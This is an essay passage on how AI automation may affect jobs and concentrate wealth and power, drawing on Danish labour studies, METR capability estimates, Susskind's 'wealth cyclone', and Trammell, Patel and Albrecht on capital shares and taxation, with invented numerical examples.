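In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that chatbots had no detectable effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, in late 2023 and again in 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an average change of more than one percent in either. Users reported saving about three percent of their time, a little over an hour in a 37-hour week.

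Both studies may be right. The Danish one mainly followed people who already had jobs, and a firm can stop recruiting school-leavers and graduates without changing anything for its existing staff. If automation begins this way, the first people to lose out will be those who have never had the income or status of a job in their field.

The studies are also old relative to the technology. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the evaluator METR (November 2026) estimates AI "time horizons", meaning how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, after the Danish surveys had ended. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and METR finds that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. So the Danish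 result, though good evidence about the chatbots of 2024, is much weaker evidence about the agents of late 2026.

Software with a 27-hour time horizon cannot necessarily replace everyone whose tasks take 27 hours. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from those with checkable answers. At that horizon, software succeeds half the time, which is fine for a programmer who can test the result and try again, but not for a bureau that has to pay 3,000 nurses correctly on Friday. Firms also take time to reorganize, and the law requires a person to sign for some work.

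These obstacles could keep employment steady for years while machines become more capable, and then disappear quickly. After the payroll bureau automated half of its work, it still needed all ten clerks once its client list had doubled, because every new client had questions for a clerk to answer. Automating the other half would remove the need for any clerks, however many clients the bureau had. Daniel expects the demand for labour to wither gradually. Across a whole economy it might, since occupations would become fully automated at different times, but within any one occupation the loss of work could be sudden.

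## Who would gain wealth and power from automation?

If software did all of the payroll bureau's work, the clerks would lose their wages, and the clients' payments would go to whoever owned the bureau and its software. Susskind (2018) devotes more than a third of his pages on justice to this subject, in a chapter called "The Wealth Cyclone". The term refers to the concentration of wealth among people who own productive digital technology, and it suggests that the process reinforces itself.

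### How the cyclone works

According to a review in Shepherd Express, Susskind expects wealth that once went to labourers to go to the holders of patents on labour-saving technology. According to E-International Relations, these owners would also hold algorithms, data, code and AI systems, and Susskind expects the ownership to become increasingly concentrated.

The owners then invest part of what they earn, and so own more the following year. The best-known account of this step is by the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that the gap widens because the rich save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns. Susskind cites him in this part of the book, according to a blog review by quippe (2019), *Future Politics by Jamie Susskind*. Suppose one family has £10 million, earns 8 percent a year and reinvests three-quarters of it, while another has £100,000, earns 4 percent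 and reinvests a quarter. The rich family starts out 100 times richer. After 30 years it is about 426 times richer, through reinvestment alone.

In most markets, high profits attract competitors, who bring profits down. Susskind told Borek in *The Age of Technology Requires Us All to Reimagine Politics* that he doubts competition is enough to regulate digital systems, often because they "establish monopolies through large network effects". A network effect makes a service more useful to each person as more people join it. A new online marketplace may have better software than the old one, but it can't attract buyers without sellers, or sellers without buyers. In August 2024 an American court found that Google had an illegal monopoly over internet search, as Nemirovsky (2024) notes in *Technology, Inequality and the Democratizing of Innovation*.

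Ownership also brings control. IPPR's *Owning the Future* points out that business owners in general have rights over how their businesses are run, as well as over the income. That control matters more if Susskind is right that controlling technology means controlling people. In one future he describes, technology gives a few people far greater wealth, longer lives, and stronger minds and bodies, until people no longer recognise one another as equals.

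Owners can also use their wealth to influence the law. quippe thought the book paid too little attention to lobbying and pointed to Google's campaign against new European Union rules on intellectual property.

### An invented example with a rich tenth

Suppose the best-off tenth of a country earns 30 percent of all wages and owns 70 percent of all capital. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is 60 percent. Out of every £100 of national income, £60 then goes to wages and £40 to capital. The best-off tenth gets £18 of the wages and £28 of the capital income, a total of £46. If automation cuts the labour share to 30 percent, the same group gets £9 in wages and £49 from capital, and its total rises to £58.

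| Share of all income going to the best-off tenth | Labour share 60% | Labour share 30% |
|---|---|---|
| The tenth owns 70% of capital | 46% | 58% |
| Everyone owns an equal amount of capital | 22% | 16% |

The same automation can widen inequality in one country and narrow it in another, depending on who owns the machines. IPPR's *Ownership and inequality in the robotic age* concludes that a rising capital share will necessarily increase inequality, but only because so few people own capital. It estimates that British jobs with the technical potential for automation pay £290 billion a year, a third of all wages. If all of that went to owners instead, a labour share of 60 percent would fall to 40 percent.

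In the unequal country, the combined share of everyone outside the top tenth falls from 54 percent of national income to 42 percent. National income would have to grow by 29 percent to leave them no worse off in absolute terms. For a payroll clerk who owns no capital, it would have to double, because her share halves along with the labour share.

### Who owns capital today

Real countries look much more like the top row of the table. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel collect American figures in their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42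 percent held no shares in 2022.

The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing. Trammell and Patel doubt that automation will raise the value of cheap houses much, since houses are not used to make computers or robots. Much of the growth in AI is also in private companies that ordinary savers cannot invest in. Private firms now hold 19 percent of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000.

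Labour's share of income in rich countries has historically moved between 60 and 80 percent, with the rest going to capital. A fall in labour's share to 30 percent would be far below that range.

### Will capital's share keep rising?

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In the past, capital needed workers to use it. A carpenter with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated hammers, the return on each one fell and the carpenter's wage rose.

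How strongly this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. In an example from Albrecht (2026), *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment relative to labour, so the elasticity is 2. Suppose a country has an income of £100 and capital of £400 that earns 10 percent, and the owners of the capital double it to £800. The standard formula, which holds the elasticity constant, gives these results.

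| | Before | After, if elasticity is 0.5 | After, if elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | £100 | £125 | £136 |
| Return on capital | 10% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Income from capital | £40 | £31 | £66 |
| Wages | £60 | £94 | £70 |
| Capital's share | 40% | 25% | 49% |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.5, doubling the owners' capital reduces their income from it. Most estimates of the elasticity in the past are below 1, and Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates. They expect AI and robotics to push it above 1, because robots can use extra tools when there are no workers to use them. Capital's share of income would then rise as owners accumulated more capital, and Trammell and Patel think it would eventually approach 100 percent.

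Albrecht finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise, but not that it will reach 100 percent. Labour's share would reach zero only if machines could perfectly replace people at everything, or if capital grew forever. Capital would grow forever only if its return after depreciation stayed above what savers demand, perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year, no matter how much capital already existed. Shortages of land or energy could prevent that, as could rapid progress in AI, because a chip loses value when a better one appears and investors want compensation for the loss.

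This is a good reason to doubt Trammell and Patel's forecast that the richest people at the time of the transition, or their heirs, will end up owning approximately everything. It weakens Susskind's cyclone argument less, because that argument doesn't depend on such extreme concentration. In the invented example, the top tenth already receives 58 percent of income when workers as a whole still receive 30 percent. Wages also rise in both "after" columns, so a clerk who kept her job could be better paid than before and still fall behind the owners.

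### Property, patents and the data deal

According to E-International Relations, Susskind responds by questioning private property much as he questions the work paradigm. America's Gilded Age produced antitrust law, and the digital lifeworld may lead people to challenge property itself, especially strong intellectual property rights. He thinks antitrust law is inadequate because it is "structured by reference to markets, not forms of power" (quoted in Boston Review).

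Intellectual property is an obvious target because software costs almost nothing to copy. Suppose a firm spends £10 million writing payroll software and can supply it to each additional employer at a cost of £1. If nobody else may copy it and 50,000 employers pay £2,000 a year each, the firm recovers its £10 million in about five weeks. But if rivals could copy the software on the day of its release, the price would drop to about £1 and the firm would probably not write it. Some protection therefore makes sense, but these figures don't justify copyright lasting for decades.

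Nemirovsky proposes a commons of shared knowledge and digital tools, along with a "digital land tax" on firms that exclusively control network infrastructure. The idea for the tax comes from the nineteenth-century economist Henry George, who wanted to tax land because doing so wouldn't reduce its supply. The comparison is imperfect because firms built their networks, unlike land, but much of a network's value comes from the people who joined it.

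Under what Susskind calls the "data deal", people give up data about themselves in return for services that are often free. One person's data are worth little on their own. As Bennett School (2020) points out, nobody can tell whether a heartbeat is normal without knowing the average for the population. Suppose a firm earns £50 million a year from the data of a million users. If one user leaves, the firm loses almost nothing, so it has no reason to offer her more than a few pence to stay. The firm would lose the whole £50 million if all the users left, but they have no way of bargaining together.

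Giving each person legal ownership of her data would not change this much. The Bennett School argues instead for common ownership and rights of access, which suit data because many people can use the same data at once without using them up. Susskind told Borek that people a few years younger than him seemed less bothered by the loss of privacy and more concerned about the distribution of wealth. This was his impression from speaking to audiences, and he had no statistics for it. If he is right, the low price may come to bother people more than the surveillance.

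### Taxing capital, or owning it publicly

Trammell and Patel argue that a high global tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht replies that such a tax would hurt workers as long as labour still matters. Suppose that in the country with an elasticity of 2, savers insist on earning 8.2 percent after tax, and the government taxes income from capital at about 7 percent. Savers invest less until the capital stock has shrunk from £800 to £600, which raises the pre-tax return enough to cover the tax. Wages fall by £4.50, but the tax raises only £3.90, so workers lose even if they receive all of the revenue.

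If savers accepted the lower return and invested as before, the same tax would raise £4.90 without lowering wages. Albrecht assumes as a benchmark that in the long run they would not accept it. That seems most doubtful for monopoly profits. A search engine earning far more than its investors required would still be worth running after a tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat the taxation of autonomous AI systems as a harvesting problem, like fishing, in which taking more now can leave less to take later. The best tax rate therefore depends on how heavily people discount the future.

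The state could also own capital through a sovereign wealth fund, which holds shares and can pay out the returns. Suppose such a fund owned half of all capital in the invented country after automation and paid everyone an equal dividend, while private ownership of the other half stayed as unequal as before. The top tenth would get £9 in wages, £24.50 from its own capital and £3.50 in dividends. Its share of income would be 37 percent, compared with 58 percent without the fund and 46 percent before automation. The government would have to pay for the shares, and if it taxed capital to do so, it would face Albrecht's problem again.

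The state would also become much more powerful. Susskind warned in the Carnegie Council podcast that bringing powerful technologies under state control carries risks, just as leaving them with private companies does. He told the Centre for Public Impact that states "are not always benevolent". A fund with half the votes in every technology firm could influence what search engines show and whom hiring software rejects, on behalf of a government that also runs the police. The fund could hold shares without votes and still pay everyone a dividend, but private owners would then cast all the votes and keep control of the software, with the top tenth holding 70 percent of the votes.

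The interviewee in Social Europe's *Why in the digital economy workers should own more company shares* also considers state ownership "very dangerous" and wants people to own capital themselves. Owning shares in an employer is a risky way to do this, because a clerk with shares in the payroll bureau would lose both her job and her savings if it failed. People without jobs would get no shares.

### Business models, borders and class

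Hendrickson, who reviewed the book for Boston Review, thinks Susskind's focus on technology can hide ordinary business decisions. Gig-economy firms, for example, underpay their workers and give them too few protections because of their business model, not because their apps require it. Hendrickson also worries that people who see technology firms as a new kind of political body may forget that these firms pursue profit.

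Susskind can accept most of this. He told the Centre for Public Impact that people had expected the internet's network structure to decentralise power, but that the economic system in which it emerged concentrated power instead. Hendrickson seems right that the remedy for delivery riders' pay is familiar, since Parliament could guarantee them the minimum wage without any change to the software. But the guarantee would not help a rider whom the firm had replaced with a delivery robot, which is the situation Susskind's chapter is about.

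Coughlin, who reviewed the book for E-International Relations, objects that it neglects international relations, nature and existing class conflicts. He points out, for example, that digital systems depend on satellites, which other states could attack. Borders also make it harder to tax the owners of technology. Nemirovsky notes that the big technology firms already reduce their taxes by splitting their business across countries. Poor countries would be in an even worse position. They have been catching up by combining imported equipment with underused labour, and Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end this. A country with few machines would then have neither wages nor many owners to tax. Susskind's argument doesn't readily solve this problem, because it depends on the state being able to tax the owners.

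Natural resources are easier to fit into Susskind's argument. Coughlin says that the digital lifeworld depends on extracting resources. If energy or minerals limited the number of machines, the owners of mines and power stations would take part of the income and join the other owners who gain from Susskind's wealth cyclone.

On class, Coughlin complains that Susskind addresses a general "you" rather than particular groups in particular struggles. In his account of the wealth cyclone, Susskind does distinguish people who own the technology from those who don't. But some of his readers are owners, who would have to give something up, and his appeal to readers in general doesn't identify who could make them do it.
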